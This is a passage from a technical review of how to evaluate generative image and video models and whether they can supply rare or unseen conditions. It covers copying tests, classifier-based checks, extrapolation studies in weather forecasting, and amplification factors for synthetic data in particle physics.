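StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, and DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model, have almost the same FID, but the GAN is much worse on both distances. The last row shows the results of Yang and colleagues' method of training on FID itself. FID fell by three quarters, but every other measure got worse. The extra training cut the number of network runs per image from 99 to one, which may explain some of the worse results. The same method improved all four measures for another generator, so training on FID isn't always harmful. But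 a team that trains on a score needs a different one for testing.

Measuring the distance from each real photograph to the nearest generated image can help find rare conditions that a generator misses. A developer can list the photographs with the largest distances and check whether they show snow, for example. However, a generator that merely copied the real photographs would get a perfect fidelity score, because every distance would be zero.

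### Held-out likelihood

Some generators can calculate G(x), the probability density they assign to an image x. The held-out likelihood is the average of log G(x) over real photographs that were not in the training set. With unlimited test data, it equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P, the distribution of real photographs, from G, so no generator can score higher than one that matches P exactly. A generator that only copies its training images assigns zero density to new photographs, so its score is minus infinity.

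High likelihood doesn't imply good images, however. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) imagined a good generator altered to output noise 99% of the time. The altered generator still gives any real photograph at least a hundredth of its original density, so the photograph's log-likelihood falls by at most log 100, or about 4.6. If two generators' log-likelihoods differ by only 0.01 per pixel value, the total difference over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image is about 31, so a generator that makes mostly noise could easily have a higher likelihood than one that doesn't.

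Small changes in a rare condition are just as hard to find. Reducing snow from 2% to 0.5% lowers log G(x) by log 4, or 1.39, on snowy photographs, but lowers the average over all photographs by only 0.013. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (van den Burg and Williams, 2021) adds that some models assign higher likelihood to images from outside their training domain than to images from within it.

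Many generators also make the calculation difficult. GANs provide no density, and VAEs give only a lower bound on it. Diffusion models provide one in theory, but computing it exactly is impractical because it requires an integral along the whole sampling path (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026, *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*).

### Tests for copying

One can test for copying by finding each generated image's nearest neighbour in the training set and comparing the two. Pixel-by-pixel distance can miss a copy shifted by a few pixels, so developers often compare features instead. Stein and colleagues used pixel distance but calibrated it to account for plain images being close to many others. They checked 100,000 images from each of the 41 generators. Most generators trained on CIFAR-10 produced some copies. They found no conclusive pixel-level copies of ImageNet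 photographs, faces or bedrooms, although just under 0.5% of one ImageNet generator's images may closely recreate a training photograph. They did not design the search to detect collages of pieces from several photographs.

Three-sample tests use statistics instead of visual inspection to detect copying. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) compares generated, training and held-out images. The tester measures the distance from each generated or held-out image to the nearest training image. If the generated images are usually closer than the held-out ones, the generator may be copying.

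A generator may also be unusually close to the training set because it makes only typical scenes, such as clear days on ordinary roads, and most training images are typical. When Stein and colleagues replaced the training set with photographs that the generators had never seen, the results hardly changed. The test was therefore mainly detecting something other than copying, probably a loss of variety. They recommend searching for copies directly, although this is laborious.

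Van den Burg and Williams approached the question from the training image's side. Their leave-one-out memorisation score for an image x is

M(x) = log G₁(x) − log G₂(x)

G₁ is the density of x when x is in the training set, and G₂ is its density when x is left out, each averaged over several training runs. A score of 10 means that including x makes its density e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times higher. Retraining once for every image would take far too long, so the study divided the data into groups, left out one group at a time, and then repeated this with new groups.

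For a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97, or only about 0.03 for each of an image's 3,072 pixel values. The scores are best for comparing images or training methods within one dataset. High scores were not limited to outliers, and memorisation could occur early in training.

Unlike a search through generated samples, this score can identify a memorised image that the generator rarely produces. The only blizzard photograph in a training set is a likely example. But the score doesn't work for GANs.

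A generator can also depend too closely on its training set without copying any image. *Beyond Sample Copying* measures a diffusion model's advantage in removing noise from training images as

(validation error − training error) / training error

where each error is the average squared error of the restored images at one noise level. The gap was largest at intermediate noise. It also grew when the CIFAR-10 images were divided into more classes and the model had to generate from a given class, which leaves fewer examples of each. A team that labels its photographs by many combinations of weather and lighting should therefore watch this gap closely.

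A second measure applies to images during generation, when there is no correct original to compare them with. At each step, it compares the model's current prediction of the finished image with the 20 most similar training images and the 20 most similar validation images of the same class. The predictions became more similar to both sets, but more so to the training set. Image quality and dependence on the training data can therefore increase together, and a search for copies would show only the improvement in quality.

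### A classifier that separates real from generated

Particle physicists use generators to replace slow detector simulations, and they need to know both where the generated data are wrong and how wrong the data are overall. Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend first comparing quantities that experts understand, such as energy. For street scenes, suitable quantities might be average brightness, the number of cars and the share of images with snow. These comparisons are easy to interpret but can miss faults in the relationships among many quantities.

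The more general method is to train a new classifier C on equal numbers of real and generated images. Its output C(x), like that of a GAN's discriminator, is at best P(x)/(P(x) + G(x)), so

C(x) / (1 − C(x)) ≈ P(x) / G(x)

If the classifier outputs 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so such images are four times as common in reality as in the generator's output. A perfect classifier would output 0.8 for snowy scenes from the generator that makes too little snow. For all other scenes, the ratio would be 0.98/0.995, or about 0.985.

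The usual summary of the classifier's accuracy, AUC, would hide the problem. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random real image a higher output than a random generated one, counting ties as half. Here it is 0.5075, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The individual ratios are more useful. The developer should calculate them on real images as well as generated ones, because if the generator never makes blizzards, the high ratios for blizzards will appear only on real images.

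A weak classifier makes a generator look better than it is. If the classifier fails to learn what snow looks like, it returns about ½ for every image, just as a perfect classifier would if G equalled P. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend a closure check, in which the developer weights each generated image by its estimated ratio and checks whether the weighted collection matches the real one. With correct ratios, snow's share rises from 0.5% to 0.5% × 4 = 2%. With a ratio of 1 everywhere, it stays at 0.5%, so the developer can see that the classifier is weak.

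This works only if the developer thinks to check snow. Matching several quantities separately also doesn't prove that the classifier has learned how they vary together, though a mismatch on any of them shows that its ratios are unreliable.

Images can also cause the opposite problem, where a strong classifier separates the two collections by an irrelevant trace, such as JPEG compression present only in the real photographs. Its output is then near 1 for every real image and near 0 for every generated one, so the ratios contain no information about the weather. FID is also sensitive to compression and to the method of resizing, and it can improve when images get worse, according to *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026). Both collections should go through identical processing before any test.

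### Training on generated images alone

A team that wants training data can also test a generator by training a model on its output. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) trained a standard ResNet-50 classifier only on generated ImageNet images and tested it on real ones. The percentage of real images it classifies correctly is the generator's classification accuracy score.

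When trained on real photographs, the classifier labelled 73.1% of the test photographs correctly. When trained on images from BigGAN-deep, one of the best GANs of the time, it labelled 42.7% correctly. Training on images from VQ-VAE-2, which combines an autoencoder with a model that generates its codes piece by piece, gave 54.8%, although BigGAN-deep had the better FID. The scores for each class also showed some classes that the generators had failed to learn.

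Diffusion models later came much closer to real data. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023) reports 65.0% accuracy with images of 256 by 256 pixels and 69.2% with 1,024 by 1,024. The generator, a version of Google's Imagen, had trained on a large collection of captioned images before ImageNet, so part of the gain may come from that extra data.

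Unrealistic images, wrong labels and missing variety can all lower the score on this test. The reverse test, which trains on real images and tests on generated ones, mainly detects unrealistic images and wrong labels. A generator that made only clear, typical examples could therefore do very well on the reverse test and badly on the original one. *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025) uses both tests for medical images.

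The score has its own limitations. A generator that returned the whole training set would score the same 73.1% as real data. The score also depends on the task, since a classifier may learn to recognise stop signs from images with unrealistic skies. Because the score is an average, a team interested in snow needs to calculate it separately on real photographs of snow.

### Conditions missing from the test set

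Suppose blizzards make up 0.2% of real scenes and a team sets aside 1,000 random photographs for testing. The probability that none of them shows a blizzard is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%. If none does, neither held-out likelihood nor training a model on generated images and scoring it on these photographs gives a result for blizzards, and recall doesn't fall if the generator leaves blizzards out.

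Some tests would even give a generator a better score for leaving blizzards out. Realistic generated blizzards would be far from every real photograph in the test set, so they would probably lower precision. A classifier trained to separate real from generated images would learn that blizzards are always generated and would give them a ratio near zero, just as it would for absurd images. To find out whether the generated blizzards are faithful, the team needs real photographs of blizzards or some other knowledge of what they look like, because generating more can't settle the question.

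## Can a generator supply conditions that are rare or absent in its training data?

The conditions a team most wants to generate are usually the ones it has the fewest photographs of. A condition may be rare, as when only 40 of 20,000 street scenes show blizzards. A combination of familiar factors may be missing, as when the collection has snowy days and clear nights but no snowy nights. Or the team may need values beyond the observed range, as when the worst day of the year brings more snow than any of the photographs show.

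Generators tend to produce too few examples of rare conditions. They often succeed in producing combinations of conditions that are absent from their training data, but they mostly fail to produce conditions outside the range of that data.

### Rare conditions

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data*, Wang, Schmedding and Huber (2024) looked for missing content by testing classifiers across generated and real images. They used two generators trained on CIFAR-10: LSGM, a diffusion model that works on the codes of an autoencoder, and StyleGAN-XL. They sampled a copy of the dataset from each generator, trained a classifier on each copy and another on the real photographs, and tested every classifier on all three training sets. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

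| Classifier trained on | Real images | LSGM images | StyleGAN-XL images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 96.3 | 93.5 | 98.7 |
| LSGM images | 85.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| StyleGAN-XL images | 78.9 | 91.1 | 99.8 |

The classifier trained on real images did well on generated ones, and even scored higher on StyleGAN-XL's images than on the photographs it had trained on. Classifiers trained on generated images did less well on real ones. On the official test photographs, training on real images gave a score of 91.8%. Training on LSGM's images lowered the score by 6 percentage points, and training on StyleGAN-XL's lowered it by 13. Generators that make mostly typical images would be expected to produce this pattern. Wang, Schmedding and Huber concluded that the generators omit or hardly ever produce rare content, such as a car in the sea.

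The generators may not have caused all of the omissions. LSGM's images come without labels, so the study labelled them with an existing classifier and kept only those labelled with more than 80% confidence. It filtered StyleGAN-XL's images in the same way. Classifiers tend to be unsure about images such as a car in the sea, so the filter probably removed some of the rare content. The study also inferred the omissions from accuracy and losses, whereas Bau and colleagues had counted doors and wardrobes in generated bedrooms.

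*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) compared how often various attributes appear in training images and in generated ones, for photographs of faces and clothes. The shifts in frequency were small overall, but they were larger for BigGAN and small diffusion models than for large diffusion models, even where image quality scores were similar. Among saved versions of the same model, the one with the best quality score did not always have the smallest shifts. A large diffusion model is therefore the safer choice for a rare condition, but the team still has to count how often the condition appears in the output.

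Weather forecasts can be tested against recorded events. Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, yet the historical record contains enough of them for a model to learn from. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested learned forecasting models on 178 real cyclones. One of them, GenCast, is a diffusion model that generates possible future states of the atmosphere from its present state. Each model produced about 50 forecasts per storm, and the main score was the probability density that these forecasts assigned to the storm's true position.

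GenCast beat the physics-based forecasts of ECMWF, the European weather centre, on 68% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023. A later version beat them on 78% of 41 storms in 2025. FGN, which combines four networks with learned random perturbations, did so on about 90%. These scores cover only storms that occurred, and only forecasts in which a tracking program detected the storm, so they don't measure how often the models predict cyclones that never form.

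The models predicted severity less well. In the 2025 test, both underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based forecasts stayed within 10% of the reference. The training data are a likely cause. Both models were first trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates the maximum winds of cyclones, and further training on operational data with stronger winds did not remove the error. A generator of street scenes could similarly make blizzards too mild if its training photographs of them were taken only when the roads were still drivable.

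### New combinations of familiar factors

In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) borrowed a method from experimental psychology. They trained GANs and VAEs on simple images with a few precisely controlled features, then recorded which values and combinations of those features appeared in the output.

Each image in one dataset showed a single coloured disc, like a pie chart, with 5 possible sizes, 9 horizontal positions, 9 vertical positions and 5 proportions of red, or about 2,000 combinations. The training sets contained between 10 and 400 of these combinations. With 10 or 20, both kinds of generator reproduced those combinations almost exactly and made nothing else. With about 100, they also produced many new combinations while still covering those in the training set. Increasing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters made almost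 no difference, and neither did halving or doubling the number of images.

In another dataset, which showed pairs of geometric objects, Zhao and colleagues let one pair of shapes appear in only a quarter of the possible colours. With 16 possible combinations of shapes and colours, the generator mostly kept to the colours it had seen for that pair, but with 81 it produced the pair in all colours almost evenly. The pair's total frequency stayed about the same, so the colours it had seen became less frequent as new ones appeared. By the same logic, a generator that has seen blizzards only on motorways might learn to put them on city streets too, but it wouldn't produce more blizzards overall.

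These generators chose their own combinations, but the developer of a learned simulator usually wants to request a specific one. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on images of 64 by 64 pixels and the exact values of features such as size, position and colour. They left some combinations out of training, then requested them and measured the results with simple image-processing rules. The table shows how often one of the two requested features was correct in unseen combinations, by the share of all combinations included in training.

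| Features combined | Feature measured | 25% seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Shape | 93.2 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Position and size | Size | 46.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Position and shape | Shape | 12.9 | 54.6 | 100.0 |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 5.6 | 73.8 | 100.0 |
| Colour and number of objects | Number | 38.2 | 37.7 | 97.4 |
| Shape and number of objects | Number | 69.6 | 83.7 | 46.4 |

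For most pairs of attributes, a model trained on three quarters of the combinations could produce nearly all of the rest. The exception was shape with number, where the model mostly drew objects that touched and merged into one.

In these runs, the training set grew with the number of combinations. Sethi and colleagues therefore repeated the test for colour and shape with a fixed total of 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images. Accuracy still rose with the number of combinations, even though each one had fewer images. More images of the same combinations gave no consistent gain. Accuracy depended instead on how many colours each shape appeared in during training. With two colours per shape, the model generated about 40% of the unseen combinations correctly. With four, it generated between 59% and 100% correctly, and with six or more, always 100%.

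This may also explain the change that Zhao and colleagues saw between 20 and 100 combinations, since each horizontal position of the disc appears in only about two of the 20 combinations but in about eleven of the 100. It suggests that a team collecting photographs would find ten photographs of snow on ten kinds of road, in different light, more useful than a hundred of one snowy street.

A diffusion model in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025) needed far less variety, so six isn't a universal threshold. Each image showed a blue or red circle, large or small, on a light or dark background. Training used 50,000 images of each of four combinations, a basic one and the three that differed from it in only one attribute. The model then generated the other four combinations well, although each changed value had appeared in only one training combination. Attributes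 with just two values may be easier to separate, since the model has to learn only one change for each.

Video models can also generate combinations that are absent from their training data, to some extent. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video diffusion models on simulated two-dimensional scenes in which a red ball and four other kinds of object fall and collide. The four came from a list of eight, which gives 70 possible selections, and ten of these never appeared in training. People judged that 67% of the generated videos of these ten looked physically wrong when the model had trained on 6 selections, 18% when it had trained on 30, and 10% when it had trained on 60. For selections that the model had trained on, the share was 2% or 3%.

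Kang and colleagues argue that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the amount of data. Their experiment doesn't separate the two, because the training set with 60 selections also had ten times as many videos as the one with 6. Sethi and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so their results are better evidence for the same advice.

All this assumes that the missing combinations are possible. A combination may be absent from the training set by chance, like a snowy night that nobody photographed, or because it doesn't occur, like people in swimwear on a street in heavy snow. A generator can't distinguish these cases from the images alone. Zhao and colleagues made this point with objects that come only in certain colours, and regarded control over it as an open problem. A developer who requests combinations one at a time, or chains two simulators as Robey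 and colleagues did, can at least leave out the absurd ones.

### Values beyond the observed range

Generators can usually produce values that fall between those in their training data. When Zhao and colleagues trained generators on discs that were either 30% or 40% red, the most common result was 35%, which had never appeared in training. But when the two values were 30% and 90%, the generators produced values close to one or the other and almost none in between.

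Sethi and colleagues tested models on values between and beyond those in their training data. A model trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels got 96.8% of unseen intermediate sizes right, but only 51.5% of sizes outside the range. It was still reliable at 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. For position, accuracy fell from 97.4% between training positions to 29.7% well outside them. A model trained on images of two to seven objects drew the right number in 52.5% of requests for zero, one, eight or nine.

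Rotation gave the best average, 68.0%, but the result depended on the random start of training. Four of ten runs were accurate at every unseen angle, and three failed badly at the angles farthest from the training data. Rotation is also a favourable case, because angles wrap around, unlike a condition such as snow, and no unseen angle was more than 45 degrees from one in the training data.

Neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem. Going from 10,000 to 80,000 training images changed accuracy outside the range by no more than the variation between runs. A network with about 14 times as many parameters did better on position and number, but not on size or rotation. The encoding of the requested value mattered much more. The model got 51.5% of the out-of-range sizes right with a simple linear encoding, but only 7.1% with a sinusoidal encoding, which is common in such networks.

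Requesting an extreme value for one attribute can also make other attributes wrong. In a model that controlled size, position, shape and colour together, an out-of-range position reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, although all the requested shapes had appeared in training. An out-of-range size did not cause this drop. In generative augmentation, an extreme setting of δ could therefore produce wrongly labelled images, much as unpaired translation can.

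### Simple physics

Kang and colleagues also tested whether video models learn laws of motion, which would let them handle speeds absent from their training data. They simulated balls rolling at constant speed, colliding or falling. A diffusion model received the first three frames of a video and generated the rest, and a program measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames. The training sets had 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos, and the models had between 22 million and 310 million parameters.

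For a ball rolling at constant speed, the largest of these models had an average error of 0.012 within the training range after 3 million videos, close to the 0.010 that the program gave on the simulator's own videos. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427. More data did not reliably help there. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million videos.

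The mistakes suggest that the models imitated the closest training videos. A model trained on balls moving at speeds from 2.5 to 4 made slower balls speed up. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, a common form of augmentation, some slow balls suddenly reversed direction, apparently because the model was imitating the mirrored videos. In another test, the training videos had only red balls and blue squares. Given three frames of a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square. When attributes conflicted, colour had the most influence on the result, followed by size, speed and shape.

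Kang and colleagues describe the models' limit in terms of the convex hull of the training values, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. In videos of two colliding balls, the model did well on pairs of speeds inside this region, even in the middle of a large gap in the training data, but did badly on pairs outside it.

The convex hull is a useful but imperfect guide. A model trained on a single ball moving at speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 made errors at the speeds between them, which are inside the hull. The model trained on circles with three attributes succeeded outside the hull. It correctly generated images with two attributes fully changed, although no weighted average of its four training classes has that combination. By analogy, a generator trained only on snowy days and clear nights might be able to produce a snowy night, but probably not snow twice as heavy as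 any in its training set.

### Weather models without strong cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on real weather in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They created artificial grey swans by removing strong storms from the training set. A grey swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

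One study trained five versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another only on samples without a cyclone of category 3 or above anywhere in the world. Others lacked strong cyclones in only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. The study then tested the versions on forecasting 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

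All versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without any strong cyclones could not forecast category 5 storms. Its training data included plenty of weaker storms, but it did not extrapolate from them. The versions trained without strong cyclones in one region forecast them better there, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. These results match those from the simple images, since a strong storm over an unfamiliar ocean is a new combination of strength and location, whereas a storm stronger than any in the training set is outside the range of the data.

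FourCastNet gives a single forecast, and training a network to minimise its average error can make it forecast storms that are too weak. A model that generates many possible forecasts might do better. The successes that Chalumeau and colleagues report for GenCast and FGN don't show whether it would, because the training data of both models included strong cyclones. Repeating Sun and colleagues' removal experiment with a diffusion model would test this directly.

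Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, propose searching for unobserved extremes. They began with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used gradient descent through a differentiable weather model to look for small changes to the initial conditions that would turn Fiona towards the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The resulting storm followed a track like Sandy's, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower. The search gave similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

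Hakim and Agrawal list synthetic training data among the possible uses. But a search for extreme outcomes can find errors in the weather model as well as rare but possible storms. The starting point is plausible because the changes to it are small, but there is no recorded storm of this kind to check what the model predicts from it.

### Video models as simulators

Kang and colleagues trained their models only on coloured shapes, but large video models trained on far more varied material have the same weakness. *World Models* (2026), a survey published in June, finds that current video generators reproduce regularities associated with physics, such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but do not enforce physical laws. Failed collisions were still a problem in November, when *The Latent Clock* (2026) examined how to predict and repair them in generated video. This matters for driving simulators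 because collisions are rare in recorded traffic and are among the events developers most want to generate.

One remedy is to build some of the structure of the world into the simulator. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) compares a fine-tuned version of the video model Cosmos with 3DGSim, a learned simulator that represents each scene in three dimensions. When the developers removed the ground, which never happened in training, 3DGSim's objects kept moving in a physically consistent way, while those in the Cosmos videos often stayed suspended in the air. 3DGSim could also simulate several objects colliding, although it had trained only on single objects hitting the ground. In the Cosmos videos, the colliding objects merged into one mass before they touched.

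3DGSim's own developers ran this demonstration, and the comparison is slightly uneven because deleting the ground from a three-dimensional scene is a cleaner change than painting it out of a picture. The result still makes sense, because a model that stores where each object is can apply what it has learned about one object to several, while a model of pixels has to learn from examples what several objects look like together.

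### Knowledge from outside the team's data

A team can start with a pretrained generator. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion were trained on enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web, which include many things the team has never photographed. A prompt like "a photo taken at night" may therefore produce a condition absent from the team's own data.

Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, tested this on four benchmarks whose images fall into several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained a classifier on images from one domain, plus copies that Stable Diffusion had edited to look like the other domains, and tested it on real images from those other domains. They compared this with ten other augmentation methods. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives the range across four ways of writing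 the prompts.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best other augmentation | Stable Diffusion edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (art, cartoons, sketches, photographs) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 75.7–77.9 |
| Office-Home (art, clip art, product images, photographs) | 61.9 | 63.0 | 63.1–64.7 |
| NICO++ (autumn, dim light, water, grass and others) | 70.0 | 70.6 | 71.1–73.7 |
| DomainNet (six styles, from photographs to quick drawings) | 25.3 | 26.5 | 30.9–31.9 |

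Across the four benchmarks, Stable Diffusion raised the average from 54.8% to about 61%, while the best single alternative, PixMix, reached 55.9%. Most of this gain came from changes of artistic style. Only NICO++ has natural conditions as its domains, and the gain over ordinary training there was 1 to 4 points. None of the benchmarks has a severe-weather domain.

Yuan and colleagues also checked whether the prompts had to describe the test domain. On PACS, they edited the images into every domain except the one used for testing, and average accuracy hardly changed, at 76.0% compared with 76.4%. Variety of style is evidently useful in itself. But this check removed the test domain only from the prompts, and as they acknowledge, Stable Diffusion had very probably seen sketches and cartoons in training.

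A comparison in *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (Bansal and Grover, 2023) helps isolate the effect of outside data. Bansal and Grover trained classifiers on about 130,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, plus an equal number of images from various sources. One source was a diffusion model trained on ImageNet alone, and another was Stable Diffusion without further training. The test sets included sketches, artistic renditions, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

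| Images added | ImageNet photographs | Sketches | Renditions | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 28.4 | 49.8 | 42.3 |
| Diffusion model trained on ImageNet alone | 86.7 | 27.9 | 55.0 | 46.1 |
| DeepAugment (distorted copies of the real images) | 86.7 | 45.2 | 67.2 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of" each class | 87.4 | 35.7 | 59.5 | 44.9 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 varied prompts | 86.8 | 48.4 | 71.2 | 47.5 |

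The generator trained on ImageNet alone did not improve results on sketches, while Stable Diffusion with varied prompts added 20 points. Plain prompts for photographs added only 7, so more than half of the gain came from varying the prompts, some of which specified sketches and renditions. Outside data mattered less on ObjectNet, where the ImageNet generator came within 1.4 points of Stable Diffusion. DeepAugment came close to Stable Diffusion on sketches without needing any sketches, so a large gain on an unfamiliar domain doesn't prove that a method has reproduced that domain.

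Bansal and Grover then trained Stable Diffusion further on ImageNet, with one pass through all 1.3 million photographs. This brought its images closer to ImageNet, as measured by a classifier trained only on them, whose accuracy on real ImageNet photographs rose from 32.4% to 38.1%. But most of the benefit for sketches disappeared. A classifier trained on real images alone got 25.0% of the sketches right. Adding images from the original Stable Diffusion raised this to 40.1%, while adding images from the further-trained version raised it to only 28.2%. Training a generator further on a team's own data can therefore remove the conditions the team wanted it to supply.

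### What the pretraining data contained

None of these gains shows that a generator can extrapolate. The sketches were absent from the classifier's training data but not from Stable Diffusion's. When a team uses such a model to make blizzards, it is in effect drawing on other people's photographs of blizzards, so whether a condition counts as common, rare or absent depends on the pretraining data instead of the team's own. If the pretraining data includes those photographs, the team may also be able to retrieve and use them directly.

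To depict a blizzard as a car's camera would record it, a generator needs training examples that resemble that view, as well as enough photographs with the word "blizzard" in the caption. Yuan and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion trained on pictures selected for high scores on an automatic measure of beauty. A grey view through a half-covered windscreen would probably score badly, so the selection may have favoured picturesque snow over the kind that makes driving dangerous. The weak winds predicted by GenCast and FGN suggest how a bias in the first training set can survive later training on better data.

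Many developers can't examine a model's pretraining data. Sethi and colleagues point out that tests then can't distinguish generalisation from the retrieval of familiar patterns. A convincing image of a snowy night might be a new combination of conditions, or it might closely resemble a picture on the web. The difference may not matter for augmentation while the results are good, but it matters for predicting whether the model will work for the next condition.

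A large pretraining collection also doesn't guarantee precise control. When Sethi and colleagues prompted eight pretrained text-to-image models for simple objects of a given size, none produced the requested size, and the best model drew the requested number of objects only 58% of the time. "Heavy snow" is a much vaguer prompt than a radius in pixels. A team that needs a certain severity would have to measure the snow in the generated images, for example by how far away a sign remains visible, and compare it with real recordings.

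## How many real observations is a generated dataset worth?

A generator trained on 10,000 photographs can produce a million more, but all it has learned about the world comes from the original 10,000. The extra images may still add something, because statisticians routinely get more out of a sample by fitting a curve to it. Diefenbacher and colleagues give the example of ten points drawn from a parabola. The minimum of a parabola fitted to those points is a much better estimate of the true minimum than the lowest of the ten points.

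The fit does better because it adds a correct assumption, that the curve is a parabola. Neural networks rely on a weaker assumption, roughly that the distribution is smooth. If that is true, it adds information the photographs alone don't contain, and a generator can use it to fill the gaps between them sensibly, but if it is false, the generator smooths away something real. Either way, the output will not include features too small or too rare to appear in the training data.

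Particle physicists have studied this question most closely. Their simulations of collisions are slow, so they would like to simulate a small sample of events, train a fast generator on it and generate the rest. This helps only if the generated events are worth more than the sample used to train the generator.

### The amplification factor

Worth has to be measured against a particular question, such as what share I of all events falls in a certain bin. If n real events provide the answer, chance gives it a squared error of I(1 − I)/n on average. An unlimited number of generated events removes the chance error, but the generator's own share for the bin is wrong by some model error σ. Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Generative Amplification*, set the two errors equal to find the number of real events that would do as well:

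n_equiv = I(1 − I) / σ²

The amplification factor is n_equiv divided by the number of events in the training set.

Suppose a bin holds 1% of events and the share the generator puts there is typically off by 0.0005. Then n_equiv is 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² = 39,600. If the generator trained on 10,000 events, the amplification factor is about 4. A finite generated sample is worth less than n_equiv because it also has chance error. Here, 10,000 generated events are worth about 8,000 real ones, 100,000 are worth about 28,000, and a million are worth about 38,000.

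A larger model error can erase or reverse the gain. At 0.001 the unlimited dataset is worth 9,900 events, about the same as the 10,000 in the training set. At 0.002 it is worth only 2,475, and the team would do better to use its real events directly. More training data may not help, because, as Diefenbacher and colleagues point out, n_equiv has a ceiling when the network is too simple for the distribution. If the error of 0.0005 comes from such a limit, a training set of 100,000 events leaves n_equiv at 39,600, and the factor drops to 0.4.

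The street generator that shows snow in 0.5% of scenes instead of 2% has a model error of 0.015. Its unlimited output is worth 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.015², or about 87 photographs, for estimating how common snow is. But its snowy scenes vary exactly as real ones do, so there is no limit to the number of photographs they are worth for learning what snow looks like. The same generator can therefore have very different amplification factors for different purposes.

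The factor can be large when the assumption is strong and correct. Bahl and colleagues took 1,000 points from a Gaussian with a known width of 1, estimated only its mean, and generated new points from the fitted curve. For the share of points between 0 and 0.5, the factor was about 70. A small error in the mean hardly changes this share, whereas counting the real points in the interval carries the full sampling error.

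### From toy distributions to particle detectors

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2021), in *GANplifying Event Samples*, measured the effect for a generator that was not given the distribution's shape in advance. They trained a GAN on 100 points from a distribution with two separate humps, then divided the number line into bins that each held an equal share of the true distribution. The GAN's accuracy stopped improving between 1,000 and 10,000 generated points. Its output was then worth 150 to 500 real points, depending on the number of bins. A fit that assumed the correct formula and estimated only its five parameters was worth 300 real points with 10 bins and almost 1,000 with 50.

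The factor was larger when the bins were finer. In five dimensions, with 500 training points, it was nearly 4 for 243 bins and about 25 for 7,776. Much of the higher figure comes from a weak comparison, since 500 points must leave at least 7,276 of those bins empty. The GAN improved on the training data most where points were dense and least at the edges.

The next test used a calorimeter, a detector that measures a particle's energy from the shower of secondary particles it sets off in dense material. In *Calomplification*, Bieringer, Butter and colleagues (2022) trained a cross between a VAE and a GAN on 1,000 simulated showers, each reduced to a 10-by-10-pixel image. They used the model to generate a million more and compared these with 218,000 showers from the slow simulation. For fine details of how total and peak energy vary, the generated showers were worth at least 50,000 simulated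 ones, or at least 50 times the training set. For the position of the shower's centre, the factor was lower but still above 10.

There was no gain for coarse properties such as the average energy. Smoothing explains both results, because it removes the random bumps in a small sample without moving the sample's average. By the same reasoning, a street simulator might produce kinds of snowfall that lie between those in its training photographs, but it would not improve a team's estimate of how often snow falls. The calorimeter generator also produced too few faint pixels, and the study excluded the faintest from its comparison of pixel energies.

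The toy study used the known formula of the true distribution as its reference, and the calorimeter study used a much larger set of simulated showers. A team short of data has neither, so Bahl and colleagues developed two estimates that don't need them. The first trains several generators and uses the spread of their results as the model error. It misses any error that all the generators share, just as a comparison of two diffusion models does. The second trains a classifier to separate generated events from training events, then checks whether its outputs for the two differ by more than chance would explain. This estimate is stricter because the classifier can detect any kind of difference. For points on a ring, the generator had a factor of about 22 when only the distance from the centre was considered, but showed no gain when a classifier compared everything about the points.

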